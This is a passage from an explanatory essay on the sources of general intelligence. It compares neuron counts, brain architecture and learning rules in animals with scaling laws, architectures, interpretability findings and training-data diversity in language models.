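This would explain how a raven can match an ape, and Sol and colleagues found some direct support for it: bird species with more neurons in the pallium invent more new ways of feeding in the wild. The macaw illustrates the idea well, but other evidence from parrots complicates it. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* reports that four parrot species did markedly worse than the crows on the cylinder task, despite their many neurons. Neuron counts may be a poor predictor of self-regulation, or the task may not measure it well.

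Herculano-Houzel took the idea furthest in 2023, when she estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had as many forebrain neurons as a baboon and suggested that it might have used tools. *How smart was T. rex?* (2024), by Caspar and colleagues, rejected the estimate and called neuron counts "flawed proxies" for behaviour. One of their objections was that she had assumed the brain filled the skull cavity, whereas in large crocodilians it fills less than half.

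*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) continued the dispute with an argument that also applies to living animals. Body mass alone explains 78% to 82% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, about 90% among primates and 60% among birds. Even people and ravens have roughly the number expected for their group and body size. Many of the extra neurons in a larger animal may therefore serve its larger body. They could still contribute to flexible behaviour, since neurons that evolved for one purpose could help with another, but a simple correlation between neuron count and flexible behaviour is hard to interpret.

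Caspar and colleagues don't deny that neuron counts and cognition are connected, but they think the relationship is too noisy to predict what a particular species can do. They know of only one study, the one on feeding inventions, that combined measured counts with statistics that account for shared ancestry. They also withdrew their own argument that whales have more cortical neurons than people but are no more intelligent, because a new count in a minke whale suggests that the earlier whale figures were much too high. For now, neuron number looks like a better measure than brain volume for comparing birds with mammals, but it is far from a measure of generality.

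### Guppies bred for larger brains

Kotrschal and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits of Evolving a Larger Brain*, bred one set of guppies from parents with large brains for their body size and another from parents with small ones, rather than comparing species that already differed in brain size. After two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9% between the two sets. Large-brained females were better at learning to use the number of symbols on a card to find food. However, the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer young in their first brood.

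One number task is weak evidence about generality. A later experiment on the same lines of fish is more relevant because it used reversal learning, which is closely related to G in primates. In *Brain size affects performance in a reversal-learning test*, Buechel and colleagues (2018) found that large-brained females were no faster at learning which of two colours led to food, but adapted better when the rewarded colour changed. This fits the idea that a larger brain helps with flexibility in particular.

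Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, advise caution about the original guppy experiment, because two generations are too few to separate inherited differences from parents' other effects on their young. Selecting for brain size can also change other traits, and one of those might explain the better learning. The result may not extend to other animals either. Caspar and colleagues cite a study in which laboratory mice with more neurons did no better. Still, the guppies are the best evidence from animals that size itself matters, because the researchers chose the parents by brain size alone.

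### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers can vary the size of a neural network directly, as often as their budget allows. They have found that a language model's loss falls in a regular pattern as the model grows, and a formula for such a pattern is called a scaling law.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted a formula to the results, but Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants didn't fit the data well. Their corrected version is

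$$L(N,D) = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss for predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text gets longer.

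The loss is easier to picture as a probability. A model with loss $L$ typically gives a probability of $e^{-L}$ to the token that actually comes next. The table applies the formula to four models, some beyond the range of the original experiments.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 2.26 | 10.4% |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 2.06 | 12.7% |
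| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| 10 billion | 10 trillion | 2.01 | 13.3% |

The first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.09. Each tenfold increase removes about 55% of the remaining loss due to limited size, so further increases keep lowering the loss, but by less each time.

### Lower loss and wider ability

A model can get better at prediction without gaining a broader range of abilities. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style networks of many sizes on the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength rose with the number of parameters according to a regular law, much as performance does for language models. The bigger networks got better at the one game they were trained on but still couldn't do anything else. A larger network can become more general only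 if its training data reward broader abilities.

Language models trained to predict varied text do seem to become more general as they get bigger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) compared eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-3, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The researchers tested in-context learning by giving the models a few examples of each task in the prompt. On three-digit addition, the model with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of the sums right, while GPT-3 got about 80%. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of these sums and found only 17, so GPT-3 could not have memorized most of the answers. Larger models also gained more from the examples across a wide range of tasks. But even GPT-3 did no better than guessing when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

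A sudden jump in scores, like the one in addition, can come from gradual improvement at each step of a task. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 0.98, the success rate goes from 11% to 35% to 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size came from all-or-nothing scoring like this. The larger model does complete more tasks, but it need not have acquired a new kind of ability.

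### What size adds to data, reinforcement learning and thinking time

GPT-3 belongs to a period when developers improved models mainly by making them larger. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers had made models too large for the amount of computation used to train them. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the earlier model Gopher, but they trained it on more than four times as much text, so training both models took about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%.

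Reinforcement learning has since produced large gains without any change in model size. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company DeepSeek (2025) trained a model with 671 billion parameters by rewarding it for correct answers to problems whose answers a computer could check. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. As training went on, the model also wrote longer chains of reasoning before answering.

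The same report compares models of different sizes. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions written by its large model. The four compared here came from one family.

| Parameters | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
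| 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Scores rise with model size in all three subjects, even though the models learned from the same examples, but the gains become small after 14 billion parameters. The comparison is imperfect because the two smallest models started from versions already specialised in mathematics. That should have helped them most in the first column, yet the smallest model is still far behind there.

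Size also seems to matter more for finding a solution than for using one. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47% on the mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained on the large model's solutions scored 72.6%. So a small model can sometimes learn from a larger one what it could not easily have learned by itself, and its score then partly reflects the larger model's size.

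Developers can also let a model compute for longer when it answers. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave a small model extra attempts and revisions on mathematics problems. With the same total computation, the small model could beat one about 14 times larger on problems it already solved some of the time, but the larger model did better on the hardest problems. Extra time helps a model search among ideas it can already produce, but helps much less if none of them is right.

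These experiments suggest that size limits how much a model can gain from its training, but that many models are well below that limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't generally publish parameter counts, so it is hard to say how much size contributes to the strongest systems of 2026. The evidence on smaller models comes mostly from mathematics, science and programming, and a model could be good at all three without being good at unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

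### Why parameters and neurons are different units

A parameter in a language model is the strength of one connection, so its nearest counterpart in the brain is a synapse, the junction between two neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons but at least 100 trillion synapses, so comparing parameters with neurons makes many language models look larger than the brain.

Synapses are not equivalent to parameters either. A parameter is a single number, whereas a synapse changes its behaviour from moment to moment and responds to chemical signals around it. A neuron also does much more than a unit in an artificial network. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev et al., 2021) found that it took a network with five to eight layers to imitate one neuron from a rat's cortex accurately. Brains also use many of their neurons to run a body, which a language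 model doesn't have.

Parameter counts can mislead even when comparing two machines. DeepSeek's large model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, while some other models use all of theirs. Parameter counts are therefore most informative for models with the same design and training, just as brain size is most informative among related species. The scaling law for text does not predict how a raven's abilities would change with another billion neurons.

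### Is human intelligence a matter of capacity?

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) propose that people differ from other animals because evolution increased how much information the whole cognitive system can process and share between memory, attention and learning. Many other theories attribute the difference to a special ability that people evolved, such as grammar or reasoning about other minds.

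They argue that a task meant to reveal a special ability usually also requires the subject to remember several things and pay attention to them. If people have more memory than other animals, they will do better whether or not the special ability exists. A difference in the amount of memory could also look like a difference in kind. To close a nested set of brackets such as ( [ ] ) correctly, a learner has to remember both opening brackets and their order. A learner that can remember only one will never master the rule, however long it practises, and will seem to lack the concept of nesting, even though it could learn the rule with a little more memory.

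An experiment with brackets supports this. Ferrigno, Cheyette, Piantadosi and Cantlon (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, taught monkeys and people to touch symbols in a particular order and then gave them new combinations. Adults and children aged three to five produced nested sequences spontaneously. Monkeys also did so, but only after additional exposure. However, the result would also fit a theory that people inherit a tendency to look for nested patterns, since that tendency would make them quicker to produce them.

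Language models make the general idea more plausible. In the GPT-3 experiment, the design and the training text stayed nearly the same while size increased, and the models became better at many tasks, including arithmetic, that nobody had trained them on individually. But the Connect Four networks show that the theory has to assume our ancestors already faced problems varied enough for extra capacity to be useful in many ways.

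The best evidence against Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory comes from comparing young children with chimpanzees. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007) found that children of about two and a half did no better than chimpanzees at problems about space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from others and understanding communication. A general increase in capacity should have helped with both. The theory could still hold if someone showed that the social tasks demanded more memory, or that the human experimenters put the chimpanzees at a disadvantage.

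The theory also needs a measure of capacity that doesn't depend on the abilities it is supposed to explain. If researchers infer that people have more capacity because they do better on tests, then capacity can't explain why they do better. Neuron counts would avoid this circularity, but they are too noisy. A fairer test would measure memory separately in each species, then compare animals and people on tasks adjusted to need the same share of their memory. If the theory is right, people's advantage in most supposedly unique human abilities, including social ones, should nearly disappear in that comparison.

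## Does general ability need a particular architecture or learning rule?

Two brains with the same number of neurons can still differ in their architecture (how the parts connect) and in their learning rule (how experience changes the connections). Either might explain some of the differences in ability that the number of neurons doesn't.

People who say that architecture matters may mean that general ability is impossible without a certain design, that the design makes learning faster, or that the design develops by itself when a learner has many kinds of problems to solve. One capable animal without the design is enough to refute the claim that the design is necessary. To show that the design speeds up learning, researchers have to compare learners that are otherwise alike. To show that it develops by itself, they need a learner that started without it.

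### Birds without a layered cortex

Most of a mammal's cortex has six layers of neurons. A bird's pallium has clusters of neurons instead. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* (2022) lists its four main regions as the hyperpallium, mesopallium, nidopallium and arcopallium. Ravens solve many problems about as well as apes, so six layers can't be necessary for that level of ability. Chickens have the same clustered layout as ravens, crows and parrots, so the clusters don't explain the ravens' ability either.

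Layers and clusters may still contain similar circuits. According to *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* (2015), Harvey Karten described similar processing circuits in the mammalian cortex and the bird nidopallium in the 1960s, and later proposed that both groups inherited them from a common ancestor. Work on individual cell types gives this idea some support. In zebra finches, the cells in the pallium that receive sensory signals from the thalamus use some of the same genes as the cells in layer 4 of the mammalian cortex, which receive similar signals.

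Biologists disagree about whether birds and mammals inherited this similarity from their common ancestor. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* (2014) proposes that the ancestor already had several of these cell types, and that mammals later arranged them in layers. *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality* (2019) objects that the nidopallium and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium. It also cites a comparison of more than 5,000 genes that gave little support to a shared origin for the adult regions. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) still calls the matching of regions across vertebrates a long-standing debate.

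If birds and mammals both inherited the circuit, they may share it only because neither lost it. If they evolved it separately, it is probably a good solution to a problem both faced. Even then, other good solutions could exist that neither group evolved.

### How information moves through a nervous system

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, compare brains by the routes information takes through them rather than by their visible layout. They propose that animal cognition changed in five large steps.

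| Architecture | Examples | Route of information | Learning it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Hydra, jellyfish | Local exchanges, with no brain | Getting used to a repeated stimulus, simple associations |
| Centralized | Flatworms, nematodes | Mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the muscles | Combining several senses, taking account of context |
| Recurrent | Insects | Loops, so that later stages influence earlier ones | Linking events separated in time, simple abstract relationships |
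| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | Many loops that run in parallel and interact | Predicting the results of actions over different timescales |
| Reflective | Humans | The brain represents its own routes and changes them | Learning better ways to organise a task |

"Laminated" is a confusing name here, because it refers to parallel loops, not physical layers. Barron and colleagues think a bird's pallium and a mammal's neocortex probably have equivalent architectures in this sense. The category also includes octopuses, which many explanations of intelligence leave out.

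Natural selection can't favor a change for its future benefits, so an account of this kind has to explain how each step helped at the time. Barron and colleagues suggest that each new architecture first did an old job more efficiently. If a task requires the same operation ten times in a row, a one-way network needs ten copies of the circuit, while a network with a loop can use one circuit ten times. This takes longer but saves the energy the other nine copies would need. Once the loop exists, a signal can also keep circulating after its cause has gone, which gives the animal a simple working memory. Later generations can then evolve abilities that depend on that memory.

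The argument for recurrent networks is practical and doesn't show that they are strictly necessary. A one-way network could in principle do much of what a recurrent one does, but it would need so much extra tissue that an animal could hardly support it. New architectures also have drawbacks. A central brain is easier to disable than a diffuse net, and recurrent networks are harder to train. Barron and colleagues therefore deny that their list of architectures is a ranking. Honeybees learn their way around after a few short flights, and a small, short-lived animal may gain little from being more flexible.

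The proposal is speculative, as Barron and colleagues admit, because brains don't fossilize. Its categories are also too broad to explain most of the differences that interest us. Goldfish, pigeons and ravens are all laminated, so something else must make ravens more general. Barron and colleagues warn that other theories exaggerate whatever makes humans special, but humans are their only example of a reflective animal, so nobody can check that category against a second lineage.

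### One learning rule or many?

Animals with the same architecture could still learn in different ways. Balkenius writes in *Biological Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that researchers once hoped to explain all learning with a few general laws, but came to explain behaviour with many interacting learning mechanisms and innate behaviours. On this view, a bird might use one mechanism to remember where it stored food and another to learn which foods make it sick.

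The opposing view is that associative learning does nearly all the work. A group of researchers in Stockholm and New York has turned this view into a mathematical model called A-learning, which Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, introduced in an early form. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020), in *A-learning*, describe how it works. Each experience consists of a stimulus $s$, a behaviour $b$ and the next stimulus $s'$. After each experience, the animal updates two values:

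$$\Delta v(s \to b) = \alpha_v\,[\,u(s') + w(s') - v(s \to b)\,]$$

$$\Delta w(s) = \alpha_w\,[\,u(s') + w(s') - w(s)\,]$$

Here $v(s \to b)$ is the value of responding to $s$ with $b$, and $w(s)$ is the learned value of the stimulus itself. The genes fix the value $u(s')$, which is positive for food and negative for pain. The brackets contain the difference between what the animal got and what it expected, and the learning rates $\alpha_v$ and $\alpha_w$ set how much of that difference it learns at once.

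Suppose a rat presses a lever and gets food worth 1, with both learning rates at 0.2 and all learned values starting at zero. The value of pressing rises to 0.2 after one press, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three. The sight of the lever gains value at the same rate. If the rat then walks across the cage and reaches the lever, the value of walking there rises by 0.2 × 0.49, or about 0.1, although no food followed the walk directly. The model can learn a long sequence this way, working backwards from the reward.

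The values affect behaviour through a third equation:

$$\Pr(s \to b) = \frac{e^{\beta v(s \to b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{\beta v(s \to b')}}$$

The sum covers all available behaviours. If the rat can press (value 0.49) or rear up (value 0), it presses 62% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 92% of the time when $\beta$ is 5. A low $\beta$ therefore makes the animal explore more.

In *Can associative learning be the general process for intelligent behavior in non-human animals?*, Lind and Vinken (2021) simulated a selection of common animal cognition tests. A-learning could solve them if the simulated animals had adequate senses and movements, though one test also required a short-term memory trace. In the basic model's equations, each choice depends only on the present stimulus, so a task that requires information from an earlier stimulus might need extra memory. This memory serves the function that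 Barron and colleagues attribute to loops in the brain, which suggests that a general learning rule still needs a suitable architecture.

Associative learning models can reproduce behaviour that looks like planning. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated two experiments in which apes and ravens chose tools they would need later, and concluded that the results don't rule out an associative explanation. In a model like this, a tool that has often led to food becomes valuable in itself, so an animal may pick it up without imagining the future.

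These simulations show that an associative process could produce the behaviour, but real animals might make the same choices through a quite different process. The simulations also make some tasks easier by supplying the relevant stimuli and actions ready-made. In *Discerning Quantity*, Donnelly and Keedwell (2026) criticise an earlier A-learning simulation in which the options were to take the dish with more food or the dish with less.

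Donnelly and Keedwell tested A-learning in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent started on a wall between two pits and had to enter one of them. One pit held a single reward and the other held two. The agent had 1,000 attempts in each of ten runs. With the best of six settings, it learned to collect both rewards in eight of the ten runs. With the other settings it was unreliable, because it tended to repeat whatever had first led to a reward. A hand-written program with the same sensors got both rewards every time, so the sensors provided enough information to solve the task. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, also failed to choose the larger reward reliably.

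Donnelly and Keedwell say that the best setting worked partly because its high $\beta$ made the agent explore more. This is doubtful, because a high $\beta$ reduces exploration in the equation they print. Either their program differs from the equation or something else made that setting better.

The failure doesn't refute an associative account of animals, because animals start life with evolved senses and ways of exploring. Lind and Vinken themselves conclude that senses, movements and motivation are harder to explain than the learning rule. This brings the two sides closer to agreement, because if evolution has adapted those other systems to each species' way of life, much of the specialisation that Balkenius describes could exist alongside one general rule. If ravens and pigeons both have that rule, though, it can't explain why ravens are more general.

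A-learning may also be wrong in its details. *Information, certainty, and learning* (2026) argues that models based on the probability of reward can't be correct. It cites experiments in which researchers removed some of the rewarded trials but kept the spacing of the others, and the animals still learned in the same total time. In the lever example, however, halving the presses from ten to five lowers A-learning's final value for pressing from 0.89 to 0.67. A-learning would fit the experiments better if its learning rates rose when trials were further apart, but nothing in its equations implies that they would. This would be a problem for one proposed general rule, but it wouldn't be evidence that animals use many rules.

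### Transformers and recurrent networks

Most large language models use an architecture called a transformer. For each new token, a transformer retrieves relevant information from its stored records of earlier tokens, a process called attention. A recurrent network instead processes one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Hybrid models combine attention with recurrent layers.

A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so 1,000 tokens require about 500,000 comparisons in each attention layer and 10,000 tokens require about 50 million. A recurrent network needs only ten times as many steps for ten times as much text, but it may discard a detail that matters later. Developers can also train a transformer on all the tokens of a text at once, while a traditional recurrent network must process them in order. These differences affect how efficiently a model learns and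 how well it remembers, but none of them makes general ability impossible for recurrent networks. How the two designs compare at in-context learning also depends on the training data.

Transformers don't fit neatly into Barron and colleagues' scheme. Information passes through the layers in one direction, as in a worm's nervous system, but each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. A model that generates a chain of reasoning therefore reuses the same layers at each step, much like the loop that replaces ten copies of a circuit. The success of transformers shows that general ability doesn't require loops inside the network, though it may still require a loop of some kind.

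### Separate neurons for different kinds of problems

The human brain uses partly separate networks for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and understanding other people. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models develop a similar division without being designed to. They used six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, and 46 tasks from the four areas.

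For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each artificial neuron contributed to the right answer:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

The first factor is the change in neuron $i$'s activity between the two problems, and the second is how sensitive the model's answer is to that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if its activity changes and the change affects the answer.

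Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks from the same area, and by 3.0% for tasks from different areas. When a computer grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four areas. But even tasks from different areas share many more neurons than chance would produce, since two random sets of this size would overlap by 0.1% at most.

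The researchers then tested whether these neurons affect accuracy. They replaced the activity of the top neurons for one task with activity from the alternative problem, and measured accuracy on each of the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on tasks from the same area and by 2.5 points on tasks from other areas.

| Area of the altered neurons | Tasks | Loss in the same area (points) | Loss in other areas (points) |
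|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning strongly influences these averages because it accounts for 380 of the 580 same-area task pairs. If each area counts equally, the average losses are about 19 and 2.4 points. The division is still clear, but social reasoning looks much less like a single module than arithmetic, logic and programming do.

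Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain why the tasks group together, even though social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. Han and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis on GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The comparison doesn't show that modules make a model capable, because GPT-2 is also much smaller and had far less training.

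Han and colleagues suggest that modules develop because they prevent interference. If the same neurons handled both arithmetic and social reasoning, learning more about one could damage the other. Saving energy is not the only possible cause of modules. It could explain them in brains, since modules let part of the brain stay inactive, but language models also develop modules, and nothing in their training rewards using fewer neurons. However, the models learned from text written by people, so they and brains are not fully independent cases of the same design.

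The general factor in benchmark scores could arise even if each model uses different neurons for different problems. More parameters or better training could improve all four sets of neurons together, which would make scores on those problems correlate across models.

### A shared workspace in language models

A system with specialised parts also needs a way to combine them. According to global workspace theory, the human brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude, the language model made by their employer, Anthropic.

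They began by looking for internal activity that the model could put into words. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The derivative measures how a small change there would affect the final layer at the same token or a later one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over 1,000 texts. The result gives each word in the vocabulary its own pattern of activity that tends to make the model output that word at some point. Usually at most about 25 of these patterns are strongly active at once.

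The patterns also affect reasoning that the model never writes down. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, and the pattern for "spider" appears in its middle layers. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

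A workspace should make the same information available for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and all the answers changed to match. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which the model may handle outside the workspace or represent in a way the method can't detect.

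One experiment separates flexible tasks from routine ones. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in its workspace with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represented the passage's language in two forms, and only the flexible task depended on the one in the workspace. The workspace is therefore a plausible part of general ability, because an unfamiliar task often requires a learner to use what it knows in a new way.

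Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, questioned the team while it was still revising its report, and the team made some of the revisions in response (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). But the main experiments are still a company's tests of its own models. Gurnee and colleagues also point out large differences between Claude and the brain. In the brain, loops between regions help to spread information. In Claude, information spreads during a single pass through the layers, and there are no obviously separate processors competing to use the workspace.

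Training produced the workspace, but the architecture probably made it easier to develop. Every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to the same running list of numbers for each token, so the layers share a channel even before training determines what it carries. Researchers could test how much this built-in channel matters by training a network without it on the same text until it was equally capable, then checking whether that network also had a workspace.

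## What kind of training data makes a learner general?

A large network with a suitable architecture can still learn nothing beyond its training tasks, because it can usually do well on them either by memorising the answers or by learning a general method. A child who has memorised the times tables and a child who has learned how to multiply will both get 7 × 8 right, but only the second can work out 17 × 8. A low training loss doesn't show which of the two a network has done.

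The training data can affect whether it is easier for a network to memorise its tasks or to learn a general method for solving them. A network can easily memorise ten tasks, but memorising a million would use much of its capacity, whereas a general method takes up the same capacity however many tasks there are. So a natural hypothesis is that greater task diversity (how many different tasks a learner trains on, and how widely they differ) makes it more likely to learn a general method.

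Researchers can use in-context learning to test what kind of training data makes a learner general, because it can work on tasks a network was never trained on. A network that has memorised its tasks instead uses in-weights learning, which relies on facts stored in its parameters.

### Bursts, rare items and shifting labels

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained small transformers on 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its numeric label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. But in some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first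 eight, so the network could instead copy the label from an earlier drawing.

Two tests showed which strategy a network had learned. In one, the network received four drawings each of two new characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random, and then had to label another drawing of one of them. Memorised labels don't help here, and guessing is right 50% of the time. In the other test, the final character was familiar but had not appeared earlier in the sequence, so only a memorised label could help.

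As the share of bursty training sequences rose, the networks got better at learning in context and memorised less. Ordinary text is bursty too. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the example of the word "burstiness", which is absent from most documents but appears many times in a document on the topic.

Bursts alone were not enough. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as Chan and colleagues raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which also made each character rarer. It improved again when they rotated and flipped the images to make 12,800 classes. It also improved when they gave each character several possible labels, with only one in use within any sequence, and when they used 20 different drawings of each character instead of the same image each time. This last result surprised the researchers because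 varied drawings make the task harder, but the variation hampered memorising more than it hampered copying from the context.

In most of these experiments, networks that learned well in context memorised little. A useful general learner needs to do both, and Chan and colleagues found one kind of data that allowed it. They made the character in rank $x$ appear with probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

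When $\alpha$ is 0, all characters are equally common. When $\alpha$ is 1, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters account for about 29% of appearances, and the rest are spread over many rarer characters. At this value, the networks memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones in context. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with $\alpha$ close to 1. This match may be partly coincidence, since Chan and colleagues expect the best value to depend on how the network is trained.

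Recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance at in-context learning on these data, even after a thorough search for good settings. Transformers also failed when the data lacked bursts or had too few classes. In-context learning in this experiment therefore depended on both the architecture and the data.

### A small regression example

Researchers can't calculate the best possible answer for handwritten characters, so many experiments use regression instead. In the simplest version, a task is a slope $w$, and each example is a pair of numbers, $x$ and $y$, related by $y = wx$ plus random noise. The learner sees a few examples and has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. We'll set the noise variance $\sigma^2$ to 0.25, which makes a typical error 0.5.

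Suppose one learner has met only two tasks in training, with slopes of 1 and −1. Its best strategy on those tasks is to check how well each known slope fits the examples and to average the slopes accordingly:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j (y_j - w_i x_j)^2$$

A second learner uses ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples and pulls its slope slightly towards zero:

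$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2}$$

This is the best strategy if slopes can take any value and follow a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1.

If the true slope is 1 and the noise adds 0.5 to both examples, the points are (1, 1.5) and (2, 2.5). For the slope of 1, $E$ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so its weight is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. For the slope of −1, $E$ is 2.5² + 4.5² = 26.5, so its weight is practically zero. The two-task learner therefore estimates a slope of 1. Ridge regression gives (1.5 + 5) / (5 + 0.25), or 1.24, because it cannot distinguish the noise that raised both points from a steeper slope.

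A third task has a slope of 2 and the same noise, which gives the points (1, 2.5) and (2, 4.5). Neither known slope fits, but 1 is much closer than −1, so the two-task learner outputs 1 again. Ridge regression gives 11.5 / 5.25, or 2.19. The table shows each learner's prediction for $x = 3$.

| True slope | Correct answer without noise | Two-task learner | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a training task) | 3 | 3.00 | 3.71 |
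| 2 (a new task) | 6 | 3.00 | 6.57 |

The specialist performs best on its own task but fails badly on the new one. More examples from the new task wouldn't help it, since they would only raise the probability it assigns to a slope of 1 rather than −1. The ridge regression estimate would approach 2.

### How many tasks are enough?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a larger version of this problem. Each task had eight slopes instead of one, and the network received up to 16 examples. They varied the number of training tasks and compared each network's predictions with those of the two ideal learners, one restricted to the training tasks and one that used ridge regression.

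Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the first learner, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. Extra examples of the same tasks made a network more like the first learner when the number of tasks was below a threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, but better at new tasks when it was above.

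The networks above the threshold did not succeed just because they had seen similar tasks before. Even if each of the eight slopes could take only four values, there would be 65,536 combinations, and 32,768 tasks would cover at most half of them. The networks also had plenty of opportunity to memorise their training tasks, since the standard training run would have repeated each of 32,768 tasks about 3,900 times.

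It is odd that the networks didn't memorise the training tasks, because the specialist's strategy gives the lowest possible training loss and the general method they learned gives a slightly higher one. One explanation is that a list of thousands of tasks is harder for a network to store than a single method. In support of this, penalising large parameter values lowered the threshold, and adding layers or making them wider raised it. Larger networks can evidently memorise more tasks before a method becomes the easier solution, so they may need more varied training to become general.

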